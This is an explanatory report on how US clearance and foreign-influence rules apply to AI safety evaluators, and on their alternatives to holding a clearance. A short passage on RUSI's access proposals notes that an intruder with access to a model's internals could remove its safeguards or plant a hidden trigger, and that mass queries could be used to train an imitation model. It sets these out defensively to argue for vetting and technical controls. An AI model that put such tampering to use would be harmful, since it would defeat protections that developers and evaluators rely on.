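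The same guideline covers foreign property and investments, which matter more when they make up a larger part of what the person owns. A $60,000 share in a family apartment abroad is unlikely to sway someone with a house and retirement savings in California. If that share is most of what the person owns, a foreign government that could seize it has some leverage.

Foreign citizenship does not by itself disqualify an American from a security clearance. Adjudicators applying the guideline on foreign preference look for a conflict with US interests or an attempt at concealment. An applicant can keep a foreign passport but must disclose it when required, and should use the US passport to enter and leave the United States. Taking a job with a foreign government can raise a concern. An AI researcher who has worked at a government institute abroad should expect questions about that work, including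 whether any duties or payments continue.

#### Three appeal decisions

The Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* sets the procedure for cases where the government proposes to refuse a clearance to a contractor's employee. The employee receives a written statement of reasons and can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. Either side can then appeal to the Appeal Board of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which publishes its decisions without the applicant's name.

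In ISCR Case No. 00-0317 (2002), the board observed that friendly countries can have serious disagreements with the United States and have spied on it, particularly for economic and technical information. An applicant therefore cannot treat relatives in an allied country as irrelevant, although they are easier to explain than relatives in a hostile one. This matters for AI work because allies as well as rivals have commercial reasons to want it.

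In ISCR Case No. 01-03120 (2002), the board extended the inquiry to in-laws. It presumes that people have ties of affection or obligation to their spouse's immediate family, although an applicant can rebut this. A researcher born in Ohio whose wife's parents live in a country that targets American secrets could therefore have a harder case than a naturalized colleague whose whole family lives in Texas.

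ISCR Case No. 05-03846 (2006) addressed how far a good security record can offset foreign-influence concerns. The board normally gives such a record little weight, but it makes an exception for people who followed security rules in dangerous conditions while making a significant contribution to national security. The exception can help a translator who served with American troops. An AI researcher's clean record of protecting companies' unreleased models is much less likely to qualify.

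These decisions are older than the 2017 guidelines, but judges still cite them. Outcomes depend heavily on the individual, so an evaluator should not try to predict them from a colleague's country of birth. It can reasonably expect a case to take longer when the person has close relatives in a hostile country, and can avoid making that person its only candidate for a post that requires a clearance.

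### Leaders who also serve foreign organizations

An American can create foreign ties for an evaluator by taking a post at a foreign entity. Question 8 of the SF 328 covers such posts. Squire Patton Boggs notes that since May 2025, key people who hold them have had to complete a supplement, the Statement of Full Disclosure of Foreign Affiliations, even if the foreign entity has no connection with their own organization.

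The two-page supplement, which the Department of Defense prints at the end of the form, asks for:

- the foreign organization's address and business, including any products with both military and commercial uses
- the person's title, duties and any ownership stake there
- its relationship with the US organization
- the percentage of time the person spends on it and the average number of visits each year
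- whether the person has ever registered as an agent of a foreign government

A director who holds a foreign post, such as a seat on the board of a London charity, would have to complete the statement and sign it personally, even if born in Chicago. Foreign birth alone would not require a naturalized director to complete one.

Academic appointments are easy to overlook. A chief executive with an unpaid fellowship at Oxford should list it even if she visits only once a year and her only benefit is library access. The supplement does not forbid such posts, but a reviewer may ask whether her duties overlap with the classified work. Giving up a minor title could be easier than answering repeated questions about it.

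### Limited access for non-citizens

A non-citizen researcher can sometimes work with classified information under a limited access authorization. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, contractors must make every effort to keep non-citizens out of duties that may require classified access, and the authorization is reserved for "rare circumstances". The person must have unique or unusual skills that are urgently needed for a specific government contract, and the authorization is available only if no cleared or clearable US citizen is readily available. A senior official at the contracting agency must approve the request.

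The highest level it can cover is Secret, and it never covers:

- Top Secret information
- Restricted Data on nuclear weapons, or the related category of Formerly Restricted Data, which mostly concerns their military use
- intelligence information or communications security material
- information that the United States has not approved for release to the person's country of citizenship
- classified information from another government, or information another government gave in confidence

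NATO information is also excluded, except for citizens of member countries who hold a NATO clearance certificate and work on a specific NATO contract.

These exclusions cover much of the information an AI evaluator would want. A non-citizen could not check a model's answers about bomb design against classified facts or read intelligence on a foreign weapons program. She might be able to study a Secret report on weaknesses in a military computer network if the United States can release it to her country, so an Australian and a Chinese researcher with the same skills could be treated differently.

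The condition that no suitable citizen be available is also hard to meet. Even the evaluator's best engineer does not qualify if the agency could find a suitable American elsewhere. The authorization suits someone who invented a testing method that few others understand. The regulation bars non-citizens from temporary access, so the researcher cannot use it while the request is pending. If the researcher later becomes a citizen, the evaluator reports the naturalization and can request an ordinary clearance.

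### The legal limits on hiring only citizens

An evaluator cannot avoid these difficulties by hiring only citizens. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars employers with four or more employees from discriminating by citizenship status against protected workers. These include US citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and many permanent residents. Permanent residents can lose this protection if they do not apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible.

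The law makes an exception for citizenship requirements imposed by another law, a regulation, an executive order or a government contract. An employer can therefore require citizenship for the facility security officer, because the operating manual requires it. It can usually do the same for a researcher whose duties under a contract require a personnel clearance. But an evaluator that only hopes to get a clearance next year has no such requirement to cite, and advertising all its research posts as "US citizens only" would invite a complaint. The law does allow an employer to prefer a citizen over an equally qualified non-citizen, but this is of limited use because two candidates are rarely equally qualified.

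Misreading other security rules, such as export controls, is not a defense to a discrimination claim. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export-control checks had discriminated against non-citizens.

Visa holders generally lack protection against citizenship discrimination, but laws against national-origin discrimination cover both them and naturalized citizens. An evaluator that rejected a naturalized American because she was born in Iran would risk violating those laws, even if it expected her clearance investigation to be slow. The government decides whether her foreign ties are acceptable, and the employer should not make that decision itself when hiring.

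An evaluator that already has a clearance has a better way to fill urgent posts. If a new employee will need classified access from the first day, the Code of Federal Regulations lets the evaluator request the investigation before the start date, once the person has accepted a written offer. The job must begin within 45 days of the government finding the person eligible.

### A worked example of a seven-member board

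An agency wants to sponsor a hypothetical evaluator for a Secret clearance. The evaluator has seven directors, who take turns as chair: five US citizens, a Canadian living in Toronto and a German with a green card. Its chief executive is British, has held a green card for two years and does not sit on the board.

The two non-citizen directors can stay if the board passes a resolution excluding them from access to classified information. The evaluator must also change its bylaws, because the current rotation could make either of them chair. If it limits the rotation to the five citizens, all five will need clearances. It would be simpler to give one citizen a fixed term as chair and exclude the other six directors, so that only one director needs a background investigation.

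Voting rules also need checking. If ordinary decisions need four votes, the two non-citizens cannot pass or block anything by themselves. But if dismissing the chief executive requires six votes, they can block it, because the other directors have only five votes. Lowering the requirement to five would remove that power. These changes would require a board meeting and some legal fees, and neither director would have to leave.

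The chief executive is a much harder problem because the evaluator cannot exclude her while she remains its senior management official. A temporary exclusion does not help either, because she cannot apply for a personnel clearance until she is a citizen. The main options are these:

| Option | What it achieves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint a citizen as chief executive and make her chief scientist | Meets the rule if the new executive has final authority | She gives up control, and the evaluator needs a search and a new background investigation |
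| Wait for her to become a citizen | Keeps the present leadership | Normally about three years before she qualifies, followed by the citizenship process and a clearance |
| Set up a separate American organization for classified work | Lets her go on running the original charity | A second board, chief executive and security staff, with real independence from the charity |
| Seek a limited clearance under the foreign-influence exception | Could keep her in post for one contract | Needs an agency's strong support and British assurances, and depends on whether the foreign influence counts as British |
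| Give up its own clearance | Avoids any change | The evaluator must rely on another body's clearance or stay with unclassified work |

Replacing her would take longer than the job search, because the evaluator's clearance could not become final until the new executive had a Secret clearance. If she founded the charity, some donors and staff might leave with her. She might also find it hard to accept a successor with the power to overrule her, which the rule requires.

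A separate organization preserves more of the existing arrangement, but its chief executive cannot take orders from her on classified work. For companies, the Department of Defense requires an excluded parent to complete its own SF 328 and to give its subsidiary full authority to act independently in protecting classified information. DCSA would probably expect something similar from a charity that appoints another charity's board. The evaluator would then pay for two organizations to do work that one did before, which makes sense only if it expects several classified contracts.

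For a single six-month test, neither change seems worth the disruption. The evaluator would do better to ask the agency whether a few of its American researchers could take part under another organization's clearance. If classified testing will become the evaluator's main work, the board should decide who will lead the organization before asking the agency to file for sponsorship, because DCSA will ask for its officials' names within weeks.

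## Reducing foreign influence where there is no owner

A charity with foreign funders can often address the government's concerns by changing its grant agreements and board rules. The better-known remedies are agreements designed for companies with foreign shareholders, and most of them make little sense for an organization that nobody owns. The changes to grants and board rules are simpler, but they can still leave an evaluator with less income, less control over its own affairs or less freedom to discuss its work.

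### What happens after a yes

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, if an applicant answers yes to any question on the SF 328, DCSA decides whether the applicant is under FOCI, how much risk this creates, and what would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. DCSA can also act on information from other sources, so it may review an applicant that answered no to every question.

Foreign ties disqualify an organization only if DCSA judges them serious enough that a clearance would go against the national interest. An evaluator with a small, unconditional grant from a Danish foundation may not be under FOCI at all, because the foundation has no power over it. If the foundation has the right to approve the evaluator's research plans, the evaluator may well be under FOCI but could qualify once it removes that right. If a hostile government's institute could veto all the evaluator's decisions and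 refused to give up the veto, the evaluator would almost certainly fail.

A foreign interest's power over an organization counts even if it is never used. eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, the companion rule for the agencies that run the program, applies this standard to private funders as well as governments.

If DCSA finds that an applicant is under FOCI, the agency and the applicant negotiate a plan to reduce it. Under an earlier rule, the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program* (2014), a company had 30 days to submit its plan and 30 days to appeal a finding. If it submitted no plan, the agency stopped processing its clearance. The department rewrote the rule in 2020, and the current text provides for guidance on appeals but sets no deadline for either step.

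An evaluator should draft its plan before DCSA requests one, because it cannot predict how long the negotiation will take. Jones notes that DCSA does not publish how long the whole process takes, and that she could not trace the common estimates of six to 18 months to a primary source.

### The eight factors applied to an evaluator

DCSA considers eight factors together. They concern the organization, the foreign interests connected with it and, where appropriate, those interests' governments.

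| Factor | What it means for a grant-funded evaluator |
|---|---|
| Record of espionage against US targets, economic or governmental | The record of a funder's home government can count against a private funder |
| Enforcement actions for transferring technology without authorization | Most evaluators have none, but an export-control mistake with a foreign colleague could lead to one |
| Record of compliance with US laws, contracts and agreements | Tax filings, federal grants and agreements with AI companies may all be relevant |
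| Type and sensitivity of the information | Funders who are acceptable for a Secret test of network defenses may not be for intelligence reporting |
| Source, nature and extent of the foreign influence | With no shares to count, grant terms, income and board seats matter most |
| Security agreements with the countries involved | A funder from an ally with such an agreement is easier to accept |
| Ownership or control by a foreign government | A government grant is not control, but a veto attached to it comes much closer |
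| Any other sign that foreign interests could control or influence the organization | Examples include staff on loan from a funder and a funder's yearly decision on renewal |

Because DCSA weighs the factors together, strength in one can offset weakness in another. An evaluator cannot change the espionage record of a funder's country, but it can ask for less sensitive information, for instance by offering to advise on a test's design without reading the intelligence behind the questions.

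The source of a funder's income may also matter. Under the 2014 rule, the Department of Defense considered any country that supplied a substantial part of a foreign interest's revenue. A Swiss foundation funded mainly by dividends from a Chinese company could therefore have raised questions about China. The current factors do not mention this, but the last one is broad enough to cover it. The department also requested counterintelligence assessments of the applicant and its owners, which the applicant might never see. An evaluator may therefore not learn exactly why a particular funder concerns the government.

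### Agreements designed for foreign owners

The Code of Federal Regulations describes five standard instruments for foreign ownership:

| Instrument | When it applies | What it demands | Effect on classified access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | A foreign shareholder has too few votes to elect a director and no right to a seat | The board identifies the shareholder and its shares, certifies that it will not get classified information, and confirms this every year | No stated limit |
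| Security control agreement | A foreign interest has a right to board representation but does not control the organization | At least one cleared outside director and a permanent security committee | No limit |
| Special security agreement | A foreign interest effectively owns or controls the organization | Outside directors and a security committee; the owner keeps a voice on the board but cannot have a majority | Extra approval for the most sensitive categories |
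| Proxy agreement | A foreign interest effectively owns or controls the organization | The owner gives its voting rights to cleared US citizens, who join the board | No limit |
| Voting trust | A foreign interest effectively owns or controls the organization | The owner transfers legal title to cleared US trustees, who join the board | No limit |

The first three arrangements mitigate foreign influence. A proxy agreement or a voting trust negates it, because the owner gives up nearly all its power. The owner may still keep a say over major events such as a merger, the sale of the organization's assets or its dissolution. Jones points out that the arrangements that take the most power from the owner place the fewest limits on the organization's classified work.

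Every arrangement except the board resolution requires a government security committee, a permanent board committee made up of the directors who are cleared officers and the outside directors, proxy holders or trustees. Its chair must agree to any change of facility security officer. The outside directors, proxy holders or trustees must be cleared US citizens living in the United States, with no earlier involvement with the organization, its affiliates or the foreign owner. Because AI safety is a small field, the ban on earlier involvement could exclude many of the people who understand the work best.

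The Department of Defense counted 16 special security agreements, nine proxy agreements, five security control agreements and no voting trusts in 2011. The special security agreements had three outside directors on average, and the security control agreements had two. These figures are old and may include only that year's new agreements, because the department used them to estimate a year's spending on background investigations. The government paid for those investigations, so an evaluator would mainly have to find the directors, pay them if necessary and support the committee.

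#### Why they suit a charity badly

Most of these instruments are designed for organizations with shares. A proxy agreement transfers the votes attached to foreign-owned stock, but a charity has no stock. A board resolution must state the type and number of the foreign owner's shares, so a charity would have to adapt the wording to describe grants and funders' rights.

The security control agreement comes closest to fitting, because a foreign interest can have a right to board representation without owning anything. If a German foundation has the right to nominate one of an evaluator's seven directors, DCSA could ask for such an agreement. The evaluator would need an outside director, a committee, a technology control plan and an annual meeting with DCSA. It would usually be simpler to ask the foundation to give up that right.

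If a British charity that evaluates AI elects the board of its American arm, the instruments for foreign control could apply to that arm. DCSA might accept something like a special security agreement, under which the charity could choose at most three of seven directors. It might instead want the charity to transfer its right to elect the board to cleared Americans, much as under a proxy agreement. The rule allows "other similar measures", so the lack of shares need not prevent either arrangement.

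### Proscribed information and national interest determinations

The special security agreement has an additional hurdle for five categories of material that the Code of Federal Regulations calls proscribed information:

- Top Secret information
- communications security material, such as the keys for government encryption
- Restricted Data on nuclear weapons and nuclear material
- information from special access programs, which have stricter controls than ordinary classified work
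- sensitive compartmented information, which concerns intelligence sources, methods or analysis

Many AI tests that interest outside evaluators would involve at least one of these categories. A Secret report on weaknesses in a military network might not, but a test on nuclear weapon design could require Restricted Data, which counts at any level of classification.

When an organization under a special security agreement needs proscribed information, the government must make a national interest determination, a finding that access is consistent with US national security interests. DCSA decides on Top Secret and special access material. For the other categories, it also needs the agreement of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the Energy Department or the National Security Agency, depending on the subject. If only one of these agencies refuses, the organization may still get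 access to the other categories.

The controlling agency has 30 days to answer or to request more information, and can take longer if it sends updates. Jones cites a 2020 rulemaking that put the minimum delay at 60 days when a second agency must agree. This delay is a small part of the time needed for a clearance. The organization can normally renew the contract without a new determination.

A 2018 law removed this requirement for some US subsidiaries with parents in Britain, Canada or Australia. But the Code of Federal Regulations defines a subsidiary by majority ownership of its voting securities, so a British charity's American arm might not qualify. An American evaluator with British grants has no parent, so it falls outside the exemption but would rarely need it.

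The rule requires a national interest determination only when the government proposes a special security agreement. A charity that no foreign interest controls should not normally need such an agreement, so it should not need the determination either, even for Top Secret work. It could still be denied access, because the sensitivity of the information is one of the eight factors and each agency head can refuse access to the agency's own information.

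### Measures for influence without ownership

Under the eCFR text, the government treats foreign control or influence that does not come from ownership differently from foreign ownership. The examples it gives translate to a charity as follows:

| Measure in the rule | What a charity could do |
|---|---|
| Change or end loans, contracts and other agreements | Remove a funder's approval rights, or end the grant |
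| Diversify or reduce foreign income | Raise more from American donors, or accept less from abroad |
| Show financial viability without foreign interests | Show that American income and savings would cover the classified work |
| Resolve problem debt | Repay a foreign loan or replace it with an American one |
| Give oversight duties to independent directors | Have a cleared director with no ties to the funder supervise the classified work |
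| Set up a special security committee | Have a few cleared directors and managers decide matters that affect the classified work |
| Separate the part that does classified work | Create a separate team or affiliate |
| Adopt special board resolutions | Record that foreign funders have no role in classified work |

DCSA can combine these measures or accept others. For a charity whose foreign funders have no rights beyond receiving reports, a board resolution might be enough, perhaps with evidence that the charity could operate without their money.

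No university or research institute seems to have published a foreign-influence plan that an evaluator could copy. The closest public evidence is the complaint in the ISOO minutes that DCSA treats universities too much like companies, but it does not show what measures any university accepted. An evaluator should therefore explain how each foreign funder could affect its classified work and which measure would prevent that, instead of sending an agreement written for a defense company.

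#### Changing a grant

The terms of a grant are usually a sensible place to start, because a charity can often remove the funder's control and keep the money. Suppose a foreign institute pays for research on biological risks and has the right to approve the research plan, the project leader and the final report. The parties could agree on a fixed purpose and budget at the start, drop the approval rights and let the institute read the report when everyone else does.

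The legal work should cost little. The larger risk is that the institute, with less say over the results, will renew its funding at a lower level or not at all. An evaluator may not mind ending the institute's approval rights, since a funder that can block a report threatens the evaluator's independence even if no clearance is sought.

Ending a grant is more expensive. The evaluator in the worked budget would lose $1.4 million a year if it gave up the foreign government institute's grant. It might also lose joint research, early access to the institute's findings and income that does not depend on American donors. Ending the grant seems worthwhile only if the funder refuses to change a dangerous term, or if DCSA objects to the funder itself.

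#### Replacing foreign income

A wider base of American donors reduces the damage that a foreign funder could do by withdrawing. Replacing five foreign grants with one large American grant also reduces foreign influence, but it makes the evaluator more dependent on a single donor. An evaluator could also replace foreign grants with money from AI companies, but many would refuse because they test those companies' models.

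The charity may not have to reduce its foreign income if it can show that it would survive without that income. It could reserve enough American money to cover the whole cost of the classified project, including the security staff. A foreign funder that threatened to leave would then have less power over that project, although it could still force cuts elsewhere. The charity could not spend the reserved money on other research.

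#### Changing the board

If a foreign member or funder chooses a charity's directors, the charity can amend its bylaws so that the existing directors choose their successors. This removes a permanent source of control, but a foreign parent that founded the charity may be reluctant to agree. The charity should check whether its directors can dismiss one another, because without an outside member there may be no one else who can remove a failing board.

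Giving oversight to a cleared director costs less and leaves the foreign funder's other rights in place. If a foreign foundation's nominee sits on a board of seven, the board could let a cleared American director decide alone on the classified project's staff, budget and methods, and bar the nominee from voting on them. The nominee would still help set the charity's total budget, so the board should protect the project's funding in advance.

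The eCFR text describes these directors as "independent", but the Code of Federal Regulations leaves that word out. Neither rule expressly applies the strict test for outside directors to this measure. A charity could therefore propose an existing American director with no ties to the funder, although DCSA may prefer a new one.

Under either arrangement, the board as a whole knows less about the charity's work. If a classified test goes badly, most directors may learn only that the project was late or cost too much. A board that normally debates every major report may find this hard to accept.

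#### Separating the classified work

The simplest separation is an internal team of US citizens with its own manager, workspace and computer accounts. The manager reports to a cleared director. This is relatively cheap, but the team still belongs to a charity whose leaders and funders may be the source of the concern about foreign influence.

A separate American affiliate gives stronger protection if it is independent of the original charity. It needs its own board, chief executive and security officials. If the charity appoints the whole board and decides the budget every year, foreign influence over the charity can reach the affiliate. The charity could instead let the affiliate's board choose its own successors, and fund the affiliate with a three-year American grant that the charity cannot withdraw.

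The Code of Federal Regulations has several supplements to foreign-influence agreements that show what separation can involve:

- An electronic communications plan separates the organization's networks from those of the foreign interest, sometimes with separate email servers.
- An affiliated operations plan controls shared services, which could include payroll or recruitment.
- A facilities location plan covers offices that are close together, since a cleared organization generally cannot share an address with a foreign parent or affiliate.

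Much of this assumes a foreign parent. An American charity with foreign funders is not itself a foreign interest, so DCSA might allow a shared building or payroll provider. The evaluator should ask DCSA before leasing separate space.

The fixed costs would be heavy for an affiliate with four researchers but much easier to bear for one with 40. The affiliate may also depend on one agency for nearly all its income, which could make it reluctant to criticize that agency's tests. The arrangement helps protect the original charity's openness, because the charity can keep publishing unclassified research without involving its staff in classified work.

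A researcher who works for both organizations might learn in a classified test that a model is more dangerous than the charity's public report suggests, but she could not correct the report or explain to her colleagues why they should. Keeping the two research teams separate would be safer, although a small evaluator may not have enough specialists to staff both.

#### Leaving the influence in place

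The limited clearance for organizations that cannot or will not reduce foreign influence is a last resort. It is not available for proscribed information if a foreign government owns or controls the organization. An evaluator controlled by a foreign institute therefore could not use it to work on nuclear weapon design.

### Continuing duties

Under the eCFR text, every set of foreign-influence measures must include an annual certification and compliance report from the board and the key managers. It must also set out what the government can do if the organization breaks the terms. Even a charity whose only measure is a board resolution should therefore expect some annual reporting.

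The duties are heavier under the four agreements that require a government security committee. The committee's chair reports each year on how the organization met its obligations, any violations, and changes in its leadership or structure. DCSA meets with the committee at least once a year to discuss whether the arrangement is working.

These agreements also require a technology control plan, and DCSA can demand one from other organizations. The plan prevents non-citizen staff and visitors from seeing information they are not authorized to see. It can include special badges, escorts and separate work areas. An AI evaluator would also need to control who can open its code repositories, test logs and chat channels, because physical separation does little to protect test results posted in a shared channel. With these restrictions, researchers would lose some of the informal discussion that helps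 them catch one another's mistakes.

An organization that updates its SF 328 after a material change can leave out unchanged answers. It must also report talks that could reasonably lead to effective foreign control, even before any deal. According to the ISOO minutes, organizations have 30 days to report significant changes. In March 2026, industry representatives asked DCSA for more time to collect the details, proposing that organizations email their local DCSA representative in the meantime. The minutes record no decision, so an evaluator should plan for 30 days.

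Every cleared organization must also inspect its own security program at least once a year, and its senior management official must certify the result. Participants in six of GAO's focus groups linked poor self-inspections to security problems. One DCSA employee described a five-person facility where staff summed up their insider-threat program as "we look at each other and that's it". A small evaluator could easily make the same mistake, because longtime colleagues may see no reason to check one another.

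DCSA should review organizations every 12 months if they have foreign-influence measures or approval to hold classified material, and every 18 months otherwise. It can change the interval according to risk, and it misses most of its required reviews. In 2026, the Defense Department was revising the manual that sets these intervals. An evaluator still has to file its annual reports when a review is late.

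### Invalidation and revocation

Invalidation temporarily restricts a clearance, while revocation ends it. According to Jones, citing GAO, an organization whose clearance is invalidated cannot bid for new classified contracts or receive new classified material. That could stop a test halfway through if the agency has not yet sent all the questions.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, foreign influence can lead to either:

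| Situation | Effect on an existing clearance |
|---|---|
| The organization negotiates in good faith and nothing suggests that classified information is at risk | The clearance can continue, but DCSA may invalidate it until the measures are in place |
| The organization is unable or unwilling to agree on acceptable measures and carry them out | DCSA invalidates the clearance |
| No measures can remove the possibility of unauthorized access or harm to classified contracts | DCSA revokes the clearance |

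DCSA can also revoke a clearance for reasons unrelated to foreign influence, if the organization cannot or will not protect classified information or follow the security rules. According to GAO, serious weaknesses that DCSA finds in a security review can lead to invalidation or revocation.

A new foreign grant does not automatically put a cleared evaluator under FOCI or make it lose its clearance. Suppose an evaluator accepts $3 million from a foreign government institute. If the institute receives only an annual report, the evaluator may only have to submit a revised SF 328 and answer some questions. If the institute can also approve senior appointments, DCSA may find that the evaluator is under FOCI. The evaluator could probably keep its clearance if it reported the grant on time and quickly persuaded the institute to give up that right.

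If the institute refused and the evaluator kept the money on the same terms, DCSA would have to invalidate the clearance unless it accepted some other measure. It could revoke the clearance if it concluded that nothing would stop the institute from interfering with the classified work. An evaluator that hid the grant would also have broken the reporting rules.

An evaluator can avoid most of this by making the grant conditional on DCSA's response, or by adding a clause that cancels any of the funder's rights that DCSA finds unacceptable. If the grant ends and the institute keeps no rights, the evaluator can ask DCSA to decide that it is no longer under FOCI and lift the foreign-influence measures.

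## Working without a clearance of one's own

An evaluator that cannot or will not get a facility clearance can still help with classified testing, but it gives up most of its control over the results. It can instead avoid classified work and seek deeper access to companies' models, in which case the companies do the vetting.

| Route | Who holds the clearance | Who controls the results | What the evaluator may publish |
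|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying tests that a government team runs | The agency's staff | The agency | Its own tests, and results it gets by running them itself on unclassified systems |
| Lending staff to an agency | The borrowed employee, through the agency | The agency | Nothing from the loan unless the agency releases it |
| Cleared individuals as consultants | The organization that hires them, and each consultant personally | That organization and its government customer | Nothing from the consulting unless they release it |
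| Partnership with a cleared nonprofit | The partner | The partner and its customer for classified work | The unclassified part, as the partners agree |
| On-site work at an AI company | Nobody needs one | The evaluator and the company, under their contract | Whatever the contract allows |

### Tests that a government team runs

The simplest arrangement keeps the evaluator's staff out of the classified setting. The evaluator writes tasks from open sources and packages them with scoring code. A government team installs the package on a classified network, where it can add its own questions, and runs the test. The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024), a page from one of METR's funders, reports that Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) was already using METR's open-source software. It does not specify whether the institute ran the software on classified systems.

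In the United States, one possible user is the National Security Agency. It administers classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities under a June 2026 executive order that created them, according to *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray. The order also provides for "trusted partners" with early access to new models. A proposal featured in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) calls for published criteria for choosing these partners. Without such criteria, an evaluator cannot tell whether it would qualify.

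Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials could keep their test questions classified but publish a screen, based on computing power or capability, so developers know whether to expect a review. An outside evaluator could offer to write the capability part and discuss it openly.

As with METR's Hawk software, the evaluator may never learn how well the agency used its test. The agency could install it wrongly, or the newest model could solve every task, which would make the test useless. To help the agency catch installation errors, the evaluator can include reference scores for a public model. If the agency's team runs that model first and gets 31 percent where the evaluator got 58 percent, something is wrong with the setup. The evaluator can also ask in advance for limited feedback, such as which tasks crashed, but the agency may refuse.

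### Lending staff to a government body

An agency can clear a borrowed employee much as it clears its own staff, without clearing the nonprofit that employs her. American agencies usually borrow employees under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which allows loans of up to two years with a possible extension of two more. The agency and the employer negotiate who pays her salary. Universities and federally funded research centers qualify as lenders. Other nonprofits need a federal agency to certify them, mainly on the ground that they provide research or advice to governments or universities, and the employee must normally have worked there for at least 90 days.

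This route suits an evaluation organization with foreign donors, because the government investigates the employee, not the organization's funding. It does not help non-citizen researchers, who still cannot get an ordinary clearance. While on loan, the employee is also subject to federal conflict-of-interest law, so she could not, for example, take part in the agency's decision on a grant to her home employer.

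The agency gains a skilled tester, and when the loan ends she returns to the evaluator understanding how the government works but unable to describe what she saw. Her duty to protect classified information continues after the loan, and she should expect the agency to review anything she writes on the subject, even as the nonprofit's employee. An evaluator with 30 staff also loses one of its best engineers for a year or more, since an agency is likely to ask for a strong one.

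Britain has similar arrangements. A researcher seconded to the AI Security Institute would undergo vetting for the government post, and the institute would decide what to publish.

### Cleared consultants

A cleared organization can hire an individual as a consultant and sponsor their personnel clearance. The Code of Federal Regulations treats the consultant as the organization's employee for security purposes. The consultant and the organization sign an agreement on their security duties, and the consultant works with classified material on the organization's premises or during authorized visits elsewhere. Agencies can also hire consultants directly under their own procedures.

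The contract must be with the individual. If a nonprofit signs it, chooses who will do the work and collects the fee, the nonprofit is a subcontractor and needs its own facility clearance. It cannot avoid this requirement by calling its employees consultants. An engineer who consults for a defense contractor on Fridays may work at the nonprofit the rest of the week, but her managers there cannot supervise the Friday work or ask what she found.

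The nonprofit should therefore treat such work as outside employment and check it for conflicts of interest. If the defense contractor is adapting a model that the nonprofit also tests, the employee probably has to give up one of the two projects. Even if the projects differ, a nonprofit that refuses money from AI companies would have to decide whether its staff may accept such money personally.

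Consulting is most useful when an agency needs one person's expertise for a short time. The public learns very little from it, because the consultant reports findings to the hiring organization, which may have built the system under test.

### METR, RAND and the Canary project

An evaluator without a clearance could work with a nonprofit that has one, such as RAND. METR and RAND have a joint project called Canary, which develops tests for dangerous capabilities in AI systems. METR studies whether models can act autonomously, while RAND concentrates on misuse, including biological weapons. The Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding program housed at TED, raised about $38 million for Canary, including about $17 million for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project*.

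Canary appears to be unclassified. METR, RAND and the funder describe the project without mentioning classified work, and RAND's *Canary* promises "transparent, predeployment evaluation frameworks" and results shared with other AI researchers. The Audacious Project says that the research has "enabled risk-assessment work by government entities", which could include classified work. RAND could also have used what it learned in a separate classified contract. But there is no public evidence that METR's staff saw classified material through Canary.

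RAND's clearance would not have let METR's researchers see classified material, because a facility clearance does not extend to an organization's partners. RAND would have had to sponsor METR as a cleared subcontractor or hire individual METR researchers as consultants. Canary shows that a cleared nonprofit and an apparently uncleared one can share a large grant, but RAND and METR have not publicly tested how they would share a classified project.

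RAND and METR's division of subjects would suit a classified version, though. Intelligence about weapons programs is more likely to matter for tests of misuse, which RAND handles, than for tests of whether a model can complete a long programming task alone. RAND could run the sensitive tests for an agency while METR built methods on public material. METR could publish its own part but would have to rely on RAND's results without checking them. A joint report would also need a classification review, and the agency could remove the comparison that was the main reason for writing it.

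### On-site work under a company's vetting

An embedded evaluator at an AI company needs the company's approval but not a government clearance, as long as the work doesn't involve any of the company's classified contracts. Apollo Research argues for access equivalent to an employee's in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, a September 2026 post. It says tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

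Companies can be less restrictive about publication than an agency. METR reports that the companies in its 2026 pilot risk assessment had no right to approve its industry-wide report, although it had to submit some earlier evaluation reports for approval. METR also warns that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. Its separate exercise inside Anthropic began because an Anthropic employee proposed it, which is a weak basis for regular inspection.

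The company still decides whom to admit and can end the arrangement when the contract allows. Its approval does not count toward a government clearance, so an evaluator whom Anthropic has trusted with its monitoring systems would still need a clearance to see a Secret document.

### RUSI's proposals on vetting and access

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, RUSI, 2026) is the fullest recent proposal for managing this kind of access. It draws on three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts, including staff of AI companies and evaluators. Google supported the project. The paper covers private evaluators of closed models, not government testers.

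It adopts three access levels from Charnock and colleagues, which combine access to the model with information about it:

- AL1 is black-box access with basic documentation. Charnock and colleagues suggest it for minor updates or models that pose little risk.
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for models that are much more capable than their predecessors.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for step changes in capability or when the release decision depends on the evaluation.

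They also treat time as part of access, noting that Apollo Research and Britain's institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week may be enough to run a prepared set of questions, but probably not to design new tests based on the results.

Hurel and colleagues then rate the risks of each kind of access. Permission to change a model's internals carries the most risk, because an intruder could remove safeguards or plant a hidden trigger. Queries carry the least overall, although someone could send thousands and train an imitation on the answers. The ratings are the experts' judgments, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical.

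The paper recommends security screening of personnel, vetting of the evaluator as an organization, and an assessment of its security before it gets access. It also suggests that developers tier access "depending on clearance or scope of evaluation", so an uncleared evaluator could presumably qualify through a narrow, well-defined task. But the paper does not explain whether "clearance" means a government clearance or the developer's own approval. It also sets no standard for the screening, so two developers could follow it and still require completely different checks.

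Vetting limits who receives a model, but it cannot recover a leaked copy. In one of the paper's examples, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023 without restricting what they could do with the files, and the full model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. The paper therefore also recommends technical controls, such as passwords that expire automatically and computing environments from which evaluators cannot export files.

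### Technical substitutes for trust

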